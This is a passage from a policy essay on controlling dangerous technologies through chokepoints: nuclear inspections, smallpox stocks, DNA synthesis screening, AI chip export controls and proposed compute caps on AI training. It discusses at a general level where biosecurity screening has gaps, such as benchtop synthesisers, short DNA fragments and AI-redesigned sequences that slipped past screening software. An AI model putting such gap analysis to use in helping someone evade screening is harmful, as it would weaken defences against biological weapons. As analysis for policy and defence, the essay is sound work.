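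Control of fissile material can explain only part of this. Japan owns tonnes of separated plutonium and has excellent engineers, so a shortage of material is not stopping it from building a bomb. It relies on American protection, as do many other countries that could probably build one. South Korea and Taiwan gave up weapons programmes under American pressure.

The scarcity of fissile material better explains why terrorists have no nuclear weapons. As Bostrom notes, no non-state group is believed ever to have had one. Aum Shinrikyo wanted nuclear weapons as well as sarin, and it bought a remote sheep station in Australia where its members reportedly looked for uranium, but they got nowhere. The group succeeded only with sarin, whose ingredients it could buy from ordinary companies. But it put much more effort into chemical weapons, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

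After the Soviet Union collapsed, police in several countries seized small amounts of stolen plutonium and highly enriched uranium. None of the publicly known seizures involved enough for a bomb, and a thief cannot grow more from a sample. A small leak of fissile material is therefore less dangerous than a small leak of a virus.

The controls also do little about countries that already have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. Armed forces held about 9,745 of these for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier.

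### Iraq, the Khan network and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors check its declared nuclear material while it secretly tried to enrich uranium. Some of the secret work took place at a research centre the inspectors visited. In practice, inspectors checked what a country declared and rarely looked for anything else. They uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much greater powers. Foreign intelligence services had not been looking for one of Iraq's enrichment methods, which was so inefficient that other countries had abandoned it.

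The inspections did not protect Iraq's neighbours, but enrichment was so difficult that Iraq had not made enough material for a bomb. In 1997 the IAEA's governors approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and lets them search for traces of undeclared work. The protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, exposed another gap. Inspectors who count uranium could not notice a trade in centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich it. While working for a Dutch company in the 1970s, Khan copied centrifuge designs. He used them to build up Pakistan's programme, then sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network ordered parts from workshops in several countries, and at least one manufacturer said it had thought the parts were for ordinary industry. Intelligence services uncovered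 the network, and in 2003 they arranged to stop a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya.

Khan's business shows that fissile material is scarce only while the machines for making it are also scarce. Those machines are made from industrial goods that are much harder to tell from civilian products than fissile material is. Controlling plutonium and enriched uranium therefore still requires export controls and intelligence, which routinely miss things.

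The accounting worked in North Korea. In 1992 inspectors compared the plutonium the country had declared with their own measurements and concluded that it had probably made more. North Korea refused to let them investigate properly. After several years of negotiations, it expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced that it was leaving the NPT in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006. The EU maintains that North Korea can never have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, but this position has not removed any of its warheads. As with the chlorine attacks in Syria, other governments knew what was happening but could not agree on how to stop it.

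### Iran since the bombing

Until June 2025, inspectors had a good idea of how much enriched uranium Iran had, including, by their calculation, about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Then Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed facilities. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

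The agency is particularly worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Inspectors still don't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. They did visit the Bushehr power station in September 2026, as Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes.

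Iran told the IAEA that talks about monitoring could not proceed while Iran was under threat of attack, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand access to the damaged sites unless it condemned the strikes, according to Republic World's *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Members of parliament have drafted bills to leave the NPT. TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes a senior member as saying that the state must first decide to withdraw.

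Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly points out that a failure to verify the material is not evidence that Iran has diverted it. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in June that the widespread impression was that the stock had not moved, but after 17 months without inspections, no current measurement confirms this. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years. At the Council's October meeting, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda.

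The strikes probably delayed Iran's production of fissile material because they destroyed or badly damaged its known enrichment plants. They also ended the inspections that other governments relied on to know where the existing stock was. A government considering an attack on a suspected weapons programme therefore has to weigh the chance of destroying plants against the risk of losing track of material.

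Lilienthal's consultants foresaw much of this. Iran owned plants that it called peaceful, and inspectors could not convince its rivals that they were. But the consultants were too pessimistic in expecting no security at all from a system of national plants and international inspectors. That system has operated for more than half a century with few new nuclear powers.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

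Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and in 1980 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared that vaccination had eradicated the disease. After that, the only known samples of the virus were in laboratory freezers.

Dozens of laboratories had samples of smallpox virus in the mid-1970s. The WHO asked them to destroy their stocks or send them to a few secure centres. Many agreed, and an accident in 1978 helped to persuade others. The virus infected and killed Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories had permission to keep the virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one in Moscow. The Moscow collection later moved to Vector, a research centre in Siberia.

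Controlling the smallpox virus worked largely because the virus was already scarce. Unlike anthrax, which survives in soil, it disappeared from nature when people stopped catching it, because it has no animal host. Smallpox was also hard to replace as a weapon, since the virus's natural relatives either kill fewer people or spread less easily between them.

Almost nobody needed smallpox virus for peaceful purposes. Even the vaccine did not require it, because the vaccine contains a different, milder virus. Once the disease was gone, most laboratories could give up their samples without giving up much research. Asking them to stop studying influenza would be very different, because influenza makes people ill every winter.

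Nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material, but an attacker who cannot get smallpox virus could choose another disease. Guarding the two laboratories therefore blocks only one biological weapon.

Detection is the weakest part of the arrangement. An inspector could easily miss a vial, although doctors would almost certainly recognise an outbreak. In 2014 staff clearing out a storeroom on the main NIH campus, near Washington, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and some of it could still grow. The WHO had relied on countries to declare what they held, and nobody can prove that they all told the truth or knew everything they had.

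One of the official holders of the virus may also have broken the rules. Vector had been part of Biopreparat, and Ken Alibek, a defector who had helped run it, said that the Soviet Union produced smallpox virus as a weapon after eradication. If he was right, concentrating the stocks kept the virus from others but gave no protection against a government trusted to hold it. The same problem arises with fissile material, since the five countries that the NPT allows to have nuclear weapons include the two with the largest arsenals.

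### What synthesis changes

Physical samples of a virus can be kept under guard, but biologists can now build some viruses from their genetic sequences. In 2018 Canadian scientists reported that they had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is related to smallpox and had apparently died out in nature. The scientists hoped to develop a better vaccine, but critics feared that the work made smallpox easier to re-create.

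Synthesising a virus takes considerable skill, as Vogel found with poliovirus, so the technique at first helps well-equipped laboratories more than beginners. The WHO forbids anyone to synthesise smallpox virus, but this ban is harder to enforce than physical security for stored samples. Companies that sell synthetic DNA may now be the best place to watch.

Synthesis also complicates an old argument over whether to destroy the last two stocks. Scientists who want to keep them say they need live virus to test drugs and vaccines. Opponents think this research is not worth the risk of an escape, particularly since routine vaccination ended decades ago and most people have no immunity. Both arguments are now weaker, because destroying the stocks would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone for ever, and scientists who needed the virus in an emergency might be able to make it again.

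### Luck and prediction

Both successes owe more to luck than to well-designed law. If smallpox had also infected rats, eradication would probably have failed, and Bostrom writes of the bomb, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Picking two successes in hindsight also makes chokepoints look more reliable than they are. Most of the controls on drug ingredients that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, for example, were ineffective.

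Whether a technology has a chokepoint is a matter of luck, but people can look for one before they know whether controlling it will work. Lilienthal's consultants looked for one when only one country had the bomb. The table compares their judgements with later events.

| Condition | The consultants' view in 1946 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Indispensable | Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction | Still true |
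| Hard to substitute | People may never learn to reproduce the fusion of light atoms that powers the sun | The United States exploded a fusion device in 1952, but it needed a fission bomb to set it off |
| Scarce | Rich deposits of uranium are probably rare | Prospectors found many more, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium stayed scarce |
| Detectable | Enrichment plants are huge, though they might not always be | Centrifuge plants are much smaller and easier to hide |
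| Of little value to others | Uranium has few commercial uses | Hundreds of power reactors run on it, but very few need it highly enriched |

The consultants were right about the chain reaction because it follows from the properties of atomic nuclei. They predicted geology, engineering and markets less well. As uranium became more common and more useful, the best place for control moved from the mine to the enrichment plant. The hydrogen bomb could have ruined the scheme within six years, but luckily for the consultants, it needed fission to start it. They did expect conditions to change. They wrote that the line between safe and dangerous work "will not stay fixed", and warned that the great size of enrichment plants was "not a law of nature".

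An advance check is therefore most trustworthy when the condition rests on well-established science. If the condition depends on the price or size of a machine, the enforcer will have to recheck it every few years. Smallpox fits this pattern too. By the 1970s scientists knew that the virus had no animal host, which is still true, but it was much harder to foresee when laboratories would be able to build viruses.

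Someone must also identify the danger before anyone can check, and the inhabitants of Nielsen's imaginary planet could not identify it until they discovered fire. Even then, the answer may be discouraging, as it would be for the household bomb.

### Keeping a chokepoint intact

Governments can strengthen conditions that are weakening. Since 1978 the United States has helped other countries redesign research reactors so they no longer need highly enriched uranium. Operators have converted or closed about a hundred such reactors. Each conversion removes a lawful reason to own the material and a stock that thieves might steal, while scientists keep a working reactor. The IAEA also owns a reserve of ordinary reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a country whose normal supply has failed. The reserve gives governments less reason to build their own enrichment plants, and is a small version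 of the international ownership that Lilienthal's consultants wanted.

Bostrom would go further and discourage some research. His example is using lasers to enrich uranium, which might take less energy or a smaller plant than existing methods. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear power could not make up for the loss of such an important barrier, and that the world would probably be better off if enrichment became harder. He derives this from a principle he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as better ways to detect secret weapons programmes.

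Such a restriction would be far narrower than a ban on nuclear physics, and little would be lost as long as existing plants can supply enough fuel. But laser methods can also separate isotopes for medicine, so the restriction would need exceptions. Researchers in other countries might carry on, though Bostrom argues that even a delay is useful because it gives people time to prepare defences. An enforcer could also use the same reasoning to restrict research on the lasers themselves, then on whatever makes better lasers possible, and each extension would come closer to suppressing a whole field.

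So far, commercial interests have outweighed Bostrom's argument. The American Physical Society asked the American nuclear regulator to make companies applying to build enrichment plants assess the risk of proliferation, but the regulator refused. In 2012 it licensed a commercial laser enrichment plant in North Carolina. The developer shelved that plant when demand for enriched uranium fell, and has since planned another in Kentucky.

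## Two contested chokepoints: DNA synthesis and AI chips

Thousands of harmless users depend on synthetic DNA and advanced computer chips, whereas hardly any laboratory needed smallpox virus once the disease was eradicated. Governments still try to use both technologies as chokepoints because fairly few companies make them. But new techniques are weakening each control, and one possible response is to restrict more of the surrounding field.

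### Screening DNA orders

Biologists once needed a sample of an organism to get its genes. Today they can send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. They use this DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests. Someone trying to build a dangerous virus could use the same service, though nobody is known to have made a biological weapon this way.

In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how responsible DNA synthesis companies, including the one where he is an executive, check their orders. Software compares the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

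A seller can therefore learn more from an order for DNA than from an order for most laboratory supplies. A growth vessel looks the same whether the buyer wants to make vaccine or anthrax, but a sequence can reveal that the buyer wants part of the smallpox virus. This is a main reason IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) calls synthetic DNA the best available chokepoint in biology. Its authors, who work at the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, compared DNA with more than 200 other possible points of control. They also acknowledge a large gap, because an attacker who already has a live pathogen can modify it, which is far easier than building one. They therefore consider it about as important to secure collections of live pathogens.

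Screening works best against threats that resemble sequences already in the database. A 2025 study in *Science* found that some screening software missed sequences that AI tools had redesigned, and developers have since updated the software.

### How much of the market screens

About 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA. A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union (EU). For more than a decade, many of the largest have voluntarily screened orders through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has long claimed that its members account for about 80 per cent of the world's capacity. That figure comes from the industry and measures capacity, so it doesn't show how many companies would let a dangerous order through, and nobody has published a reliable count of them.

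IFP wants more than 80 per cent of providers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Its model suggests that raising coverage from 10 to 20 per cent achieves almost nothing, because a buyer can easily find a company that doesn't screen. The benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent.

The model assumes that screening deters people as well as blocking them. IFP compares it to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which. But car thieves want to stay out of prison, and people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may not care about that. Suppose such a person picks a company at random, 80 per cent of companies screen, and screening catches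 a dangerous order nine times in ten. The order would then get through 28 per cent of the time. That is much better than having no screening, but far short of what premise 3 requires for a weapon that could kill billions.

### What screening costs customers

Software can check a sequence very cheaply, and some of it is free. Checking the customer costs more. A study that IFP cites put the cost per customer at $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs between $70 and $210, so for a customer who places a single order, the human check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent. The added cost per order would be lower for regular customers, since a company need not repeat the whole check every time.

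False alarms are another burden. The maker of one screening tool listed by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security claims a false-positive rate below 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, a company that received 100,000 harmless orders would have to look into 2,000 of them. Dangerous orders are so rare that almost every flagged customer would be innocent. But the follow-up checks the customer instead of rerunning the software on the sequence, so it can clear most of these people quickly. Gammack says screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away business, but he gives no figures for either.

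A British analysis cited by IFP estimated that each £1 spent on mandatory screening in the United Kingdom would save £3.50 by preventing pandemics. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the savings depend on how many pandemics screening would prevent, which nobody knows. Screening would still pay for itself if the true savings were a third of the estimate.

### The law in late 2026

No law in the United States, the EU or the United Kingdom yet requires every DNA company to screen its orders. The United States has gone furthest, with a policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026 for recipients of federal life-science research funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that they will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units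 of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A university that breaks the rules can lose its funding. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The new policy replaces a 2024 framework that only required suppliers to declare that they screened. According to IFP, some suppliers that did so later performed badly in independent tests. The new policy should therefore improve screening among suppliers that want federally funded customers. But it doesn't cover companies that sell only to private buyers, which can undercut competitors that pay for screening.

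Certification may also help attackers. Scientists who must buy from certified suppliers need to know which ones are certified, but IFP warns that a public list would show attackers which suppliers to avoid. A law covering every supplier would prevent this problem, and two bills in Congress would create one. The Senate version, which Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Many of the companies that would have to comply support mandatory screening. Executives from American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in favour of it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*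 (2026).

The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would require companies to screen and report orders for certain high-risk products, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The act would also cover machines that make DNA. By June 2026, ministers in the Council of the EU (2026) had only held a policy debate on it.

The United Kingdom has had voluntary guidance since 2024. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), ministers are considering a law, and one option is to amend existing legislation to require companies to check their customers and report suspicious requests.

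Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American conditions for market access may spread screening to other countries without a treaty. IFP spoke to at least one German company that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. However, a supplier that sells only to private customers in countries without a mandate has no such incentive to screen.

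### DNA made in the laboratory

Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, may weaken the chokepoint more than gaps in the law do. They are still uncommon, but manufacturers are increasing the length of the sequences they can make. If they become ordinary equipment, a government that now watches about 200 companies might have to watch thousands of laboratories, where no outside company sees what the user makes.

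The new American policy requires benchtop synthesisers to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. Manufacturers can build this lock into new machines much more easily than they can add it to the thousands already in use. The lock would have to withstand an owner with plenty of time and privacy to defeat it, a problem that a mail-order company doesn't have. When IFP published its strategy in June, it knew of nobody working full time on securing these machines.

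Companies that sell only short pieces of DNA are also harder to control. There may be five times as many of them as gene-length providers, and a short piece reveals less about the buyer's intent. In November, Sentinel Bio's *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) said new ways of joining short pieces meant that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself. Sentinel Bio is now funding work on screening shorter sequences and has started a programme on contract research companies, automated laboratories, and physical materials such as live pathogens.

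Sentinel Bio's strategy has therefore widened from genes to shorter fragments, then to the machines that make them and to laboratories that do biological work for others. The entanglement argument predicts this expansion. But each addition adds another check on what customers want, and most customers pass. A biologist might have to prove her identity to four kinds of supplier instead of one, which would be tedious but wouldn't stop her research. IFP proposes a shared credential so that scientists would need to prove their identity only once.

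### Why advanced chips are scarce

Developers train large AI models on specialised chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. Printing the finest patterns on these chips requires extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that do this. Each machine costs well over $100 million and contains parts that ASML can buy from only one supplier. Taiwan's TSMC uses the machines to make most leading AI chips, including those designed by the American company Nvidia. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make nearly all the high-speed memory that these chips need.

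This supply chain is more concentrated than the one for DNA and far more expensive to reproduce. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, but it had not yet produced working chips. Chinese manufacturers make AI chips with older equipment, though in smaller numbers and with lower performance.

It is hard to tell from AI chips what their owners are using them for. The chips perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and the same arithmetic can forecast the weather, translate speech, predict the shape of a protein or train a model that finds flaws in software. A chip has nothing comparable to the sequence in a DNA order, which can be screened. The number of chips is a better guide, since training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them for months, in buildings that use as much electricity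 as a city, while a hospital analysing scans needs far fewer. But large technology companies also use huge numbers of chips to answer harmless questions from their customers.

### Export controls and smuggling

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Reuters reported in January 2020 that the Dutch government had licensed one sale to a Chinese customer in 2018, then declined to renew the licence in 2019 under American pressure. Nvidia responded to the chip rules by designing slower versions of its chips that fell just under the limits, and a year later the American government changed the limits to cover them. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20.

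In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued a much wider rule, which would have limited chip exports to most countries, partly because chips were reaching China through other places. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. It also blocked sales of the H20 to China in April, then allowed them in the summer, and in December announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has reviewed applications to sell such chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them.

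Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China vary widely. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached China in three months of 2025. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, some relabelled with the name of an invented company.

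Chips, like fissile material, don't multiply, so a smuggler supplying a leading AI developer has to move thousands of them, which leaves invoices and shipping records. Even at the middle estimate, the smuggled chips would be enough for a very large data centre if one buyer controlled them all, but they are probably scattered among many. Chinese companies can also rent computing power from data centres abroad, often legally, instead of smuggling chips.

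The controls have therefore made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting it off. Their stated purpose has been to slow a rival, which they can do even if some chips get through. Preventing anyone in the world from training a particular kind of model would be much harder, and would require the United States to limit its own companies too.

### Better algorithms

A limit on chips also weakens over time even if everyone complies, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A stock of chips too small to train a given model today may be large enough to train an equally capable one in a few years.

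Epoch AI, a research organisation, studied language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly three times a year. The plausible range for the halving time was five to 14 months. Epoch later estimated the gain at about six times a year, also with a wide margin of error. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, argued for a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* (2025), with estimates from 16 to 60 times a year.

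Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly it becomes cheaper to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Latecomers may well advance faster than the developers at the front, because they can copy published methods and train on the answers of stronger models. For a limit on chips, the catch-up rate is often more relevant than the rate at the front, because the enforcer wants to know when a small group could reproduce an existing dangerous model. It would matter less if the limit had stopped everyone from building such a model, since the group would have nothing to copy.

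If the computation required falls by a factor of g each year, someone with 1/K of the computation needed now must wait log K / log g years. The table shows the wait for people with a hundredth and a thousandth of what they need.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Wait with 1/100 of the computing power | Wait with 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
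| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

These are simple extrapolations, and a strict limit on chips might slow the trend, because researchers test new methods by running experiments, many of which use large numbers of chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the most important improvements help large models much more than small ones. If that is right, people confined to small training runs would gain less than the usual figures suggest. Even so, the slowest rate in the table would erase a hundredfold margin in about four years, unless progress slowed.

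### From limiting chips to limiting research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that deals with this erosion directly. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI that greatly surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. For comparison, Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

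To enforce the limits, members would track AI chips and have inspectors monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading chip of 2023. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed in practice, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach the forbidden level of 10^24 operations and 18 days to reach the monitored level. Training a forbidden model on an unmonitored cluster would therefore be very slow, as long as 10^24 remains the right limit.

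Research could move that line. Someone might discover how to train a dangerous model with 10^22 operations, or how to spread the training over many small clusters that inspectors don't watch. The MIRI researchers therefore want members to prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They propose interviewing researchers, among other checks on compliance. People could keep using today's AI systems, and the ban would last until developers could proceed safely.

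Their reasoning is sound up to a point. If algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on chips will fail at some point, and nobody can make a published algorithm secret again. But the agreement's controls extend from a few factories to what scientists may study. The authorities in the easy nukes story likewise went from guarding one secret to closing physics departments, because ordinary research could rediscover it.

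One objection is that the prohibition's scope would be hard to define. Engineers who find a way to train models with less electricity are usually trying to save money, and their method may help a hospital as much as a laboratory working on superintelligence. Much of computer science and statistics could contribute to better training, including work by people who have never thought about AI. Somebody would have to decide which research "advances towards" superintelligence before anyone knew the results. Scientists made the same complaint about the American policy on gain-of-function research. A regulator might miss an important discovery if it drew the line narrowly, and fear of doing so would give it reason to draw the line very widely.

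The ban would also restrict free inquiry. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an American appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so the United States might struggle to carry out its part of the agreement. People who think superintelligence could kill everyone may reasonably answer that some research is too dangerous to allow, as did the scientists who proposed a halt to mirror bacteria. But mirror bacteria are one project that almost nobody was pursuing, while a large profession works every day on making AI more efficient.

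A ban on AI research would be harder to enforce than controls on chips, because inspectors can count chips but a researcher can have an idea anywhere. In 1979 the American government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It abandoned the case after others published similar information. The leak did little harm, since readers still had no fissile material, but anybody with a modest number of chips could try a leaked algorithm. An imperfect ban could still slow progress. Companies would stop paying for the work, journals would stop publishing it, and most researchers would obey the law. The few who didn't would have to work in secret with small experiments, and Ouagrham-Gormley's study of weapons programmes suggests that secrecy can hold people back badly.

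The MIRI researchers think their draft would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now. They concede that advances in AI could make it less effective and that governments currently lack the will to adopt it.

### Lowering the limit instead

Aguirre would ban full AGI but keep Tool AI legal, using limits on computing power. *Keep the Future Human* suggests an initial limit of 10^27 operations for training a model, a thousand times the level that MIRI's draft would forbid, and another limit on how fast a system may run. Researchers could publish what they liked, because governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

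This avoids most of the objections about free inquiry, but the cap would affect more and more people. At the same 40 per cent rate, reaching 10^27 operations in a month takes about a million H100s, so at first the cap would bind only the very largest developers. Suppose governments lowered it just fast enough to keep a dangerous capability out of reach. If efficiency tripled each year, after five years the cap would allow about 4,000 chips for a month. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, it would allow about 125, as many as some universities own. At 16-fold a year, it would allow a single chip for four weeks, and at 60-fold, a single chip for less than an hour. Chips also become faster, so owners of ordinary computers would come within reach of the limit even sooner.

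Long before then, the cap would no longer target a chokepoint. To enforce it, a government would have to monitor every university and many businesses, and it would forbid a great deal of harmless computing. Aguirre's exemption for limited tools would help only if inspectors could tell which computations were for exempt tools. MIRI's draft would mostly burden AI researchers, while a falling cap would eventually burden everyone who uses a computer for demanding work. The choice between them depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, a government could lower Aguirre's cap for several years without troubling many people, but if it rose 60-fold each year, the cap would affect many people almost as soon as the law passed.

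### More time or wider bans

IFP explicitly supports DNA screening as a way to buy time until better vaccines, treatments and protective equipment are ready, which it expects to be the lasting solution. If screening holds until then, the chokepoint can weaken afterwards without anyone needing to close down biology. The plan also has a stopping point, because each new defence reduces the harm that could come from a dangerous order that screening misses.

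AI chips offer less assurance of this kind. The MIRI researchers want time for developers to learn how to build superintelligence safely, but nobody knows how long that will take, and the limits on chips weaken in the meantime. An enforcer who wanted to keep the danger out of reach the whole time would have to restrict research, keep lowering the cap, or both. The entanglement argument is largely right about where that enforcer's policy would lead, even though the policy starts with one of the most concentrated industries in the world.

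Actual governments have behaved differently. When chips leaked through other countries, the US government wrote an export rule covering most of the world, then dropped it and allowed more sales to China. When its 2024 framework for DNA synthesis proved too easy to satisfy, it tightened the requirements for federally funded buyers but not for private ones. In both cases officials accepted some leakage to protect trade and research. They could do so because no leak had yet led to a catastrophe and nobody had ordered them to prevent every leak.

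## When broad suppression is the cheapest enforcement

If the same officials had been told to prevent every leak, they would probably have kept the worldwide chip rule and made every DNA company screen its orders, because lost trade and research would not have concerned them. Premise 4 holds that broad suppression burdens such an enforcer less than a targeted ban does, but whether that is true depends on which burdens the enforcer counts.

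### Three kinds of cost

An enforcer comparing policies can add up three costs:

C + rH + wB

C is the cost of enforcement, such as inspectors, laboratories and courts. The residual risk, r, is the probability that the prohibited harm occurs despite enforcement. H is the size of that harm, so rH is the expected harm. B is the forgone benefit, the value of the harmless activity that the ban prevents. The weight w measures how much the enforcer cares about that loss, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the people who bear it). When w is 1, the total is the cost to society as a whole. An enforcer with a narrow mandate is instructed only to prevent specified outcomes, so its w is 0.

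The numbers in this example are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Policy | Enforcement cost (C) | Residual risk (r) | Forgone benefit (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ban | 100 | 1% | 0 |
| Chokepoint control | 50 | 0.2% | 50 |
| Broad suppression | 20 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The targeted ban is expensive because inspectors have to sort a few violators from many innocent people. Suppression is cheap because a total ban removes most innocent explanations. The totals are:

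| Policy | H = 50,000, w = 1 | H = 50,000, w = 0 | H = 500,000, w = 1 | H = 500,000, w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted ban | 600 | 600 | 5,100 | 5,100 |
| Chokepoint control | 200 | 150 | 1,100 | 1,050 |
| Broad suppression | 1,070 | 70 | 1,520 | 520 |

When the harm is 50,000, controlling the chokepoint is by far the best policy for society. But an enforcer with a narrow mandate sees a cost of 150 for controlling the chokepoint and 70 for suppression, so it suppresses the whole field. The enforcer saves 80 units, while everyone else loses an extra 950 in forgone benefit.

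The enforcer would need to care only a little about other people to choose differently. In this example, it would prefer the chokepoint to closing the field at any w above about 0.08. Without a chokepoint, it would prefer the targeted ban only at a w above 0.53, so even an enforcer that gave half weight to everyone else's losses would close the field. A chokepoint therefore protects a field partly by making the outcome depend less on how much the enforcer cares about other people.

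When the harm is 500,000, the chokepoint is still best for society, but suppression now causes a far smaller loss than the targeted ban. If no chokepoint exists, even someone who counts every lost medicine in full should prefer suppression for any harm above about 102,000. Suppression beats the chokepoint for society only when the harm exceeds 920,000. So a government that closes a field is not necessarily ignoring the people who depend on it.

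The enforcement budget also matters less as the harm, H, grows. When H is 500,000, expected harm makes up 98 per cent of the targeted ban's total cost. An enforcer that must succeed regardless of expense in effect treats H as unlimited, so it will choose the policy with the lowest residual risk, even if that policy is the most expensive to run. For such an enforcer, premise 4 depends only on its claim about leakage.

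### Whether suppression is really cheap

Ordinary regulation offers some support for a low C. Economists often advise taxing a harmful activity instead of limiting it, but governments commonly impose limits, such as fishing rules, zoning and the "blue laws" that close shops on Sundays. Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue that enforcement costs are crucial to explaining this, because a breach of a limit may be cheaper to detect than an unpaid tax. To collect a tax on Sunday sales, for example, an inspector would have to examine each shop's accounts, but anyone walking past can see that a shop is open.

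The crude rule may then be better for society as well as for the inspector. Sunday closing takes away one shopping day in seven, and most shoppers can buy the same things on Saturday. Closing a branch of medicine would save inspectors the same kind of effort but do much more harm to everyone else.

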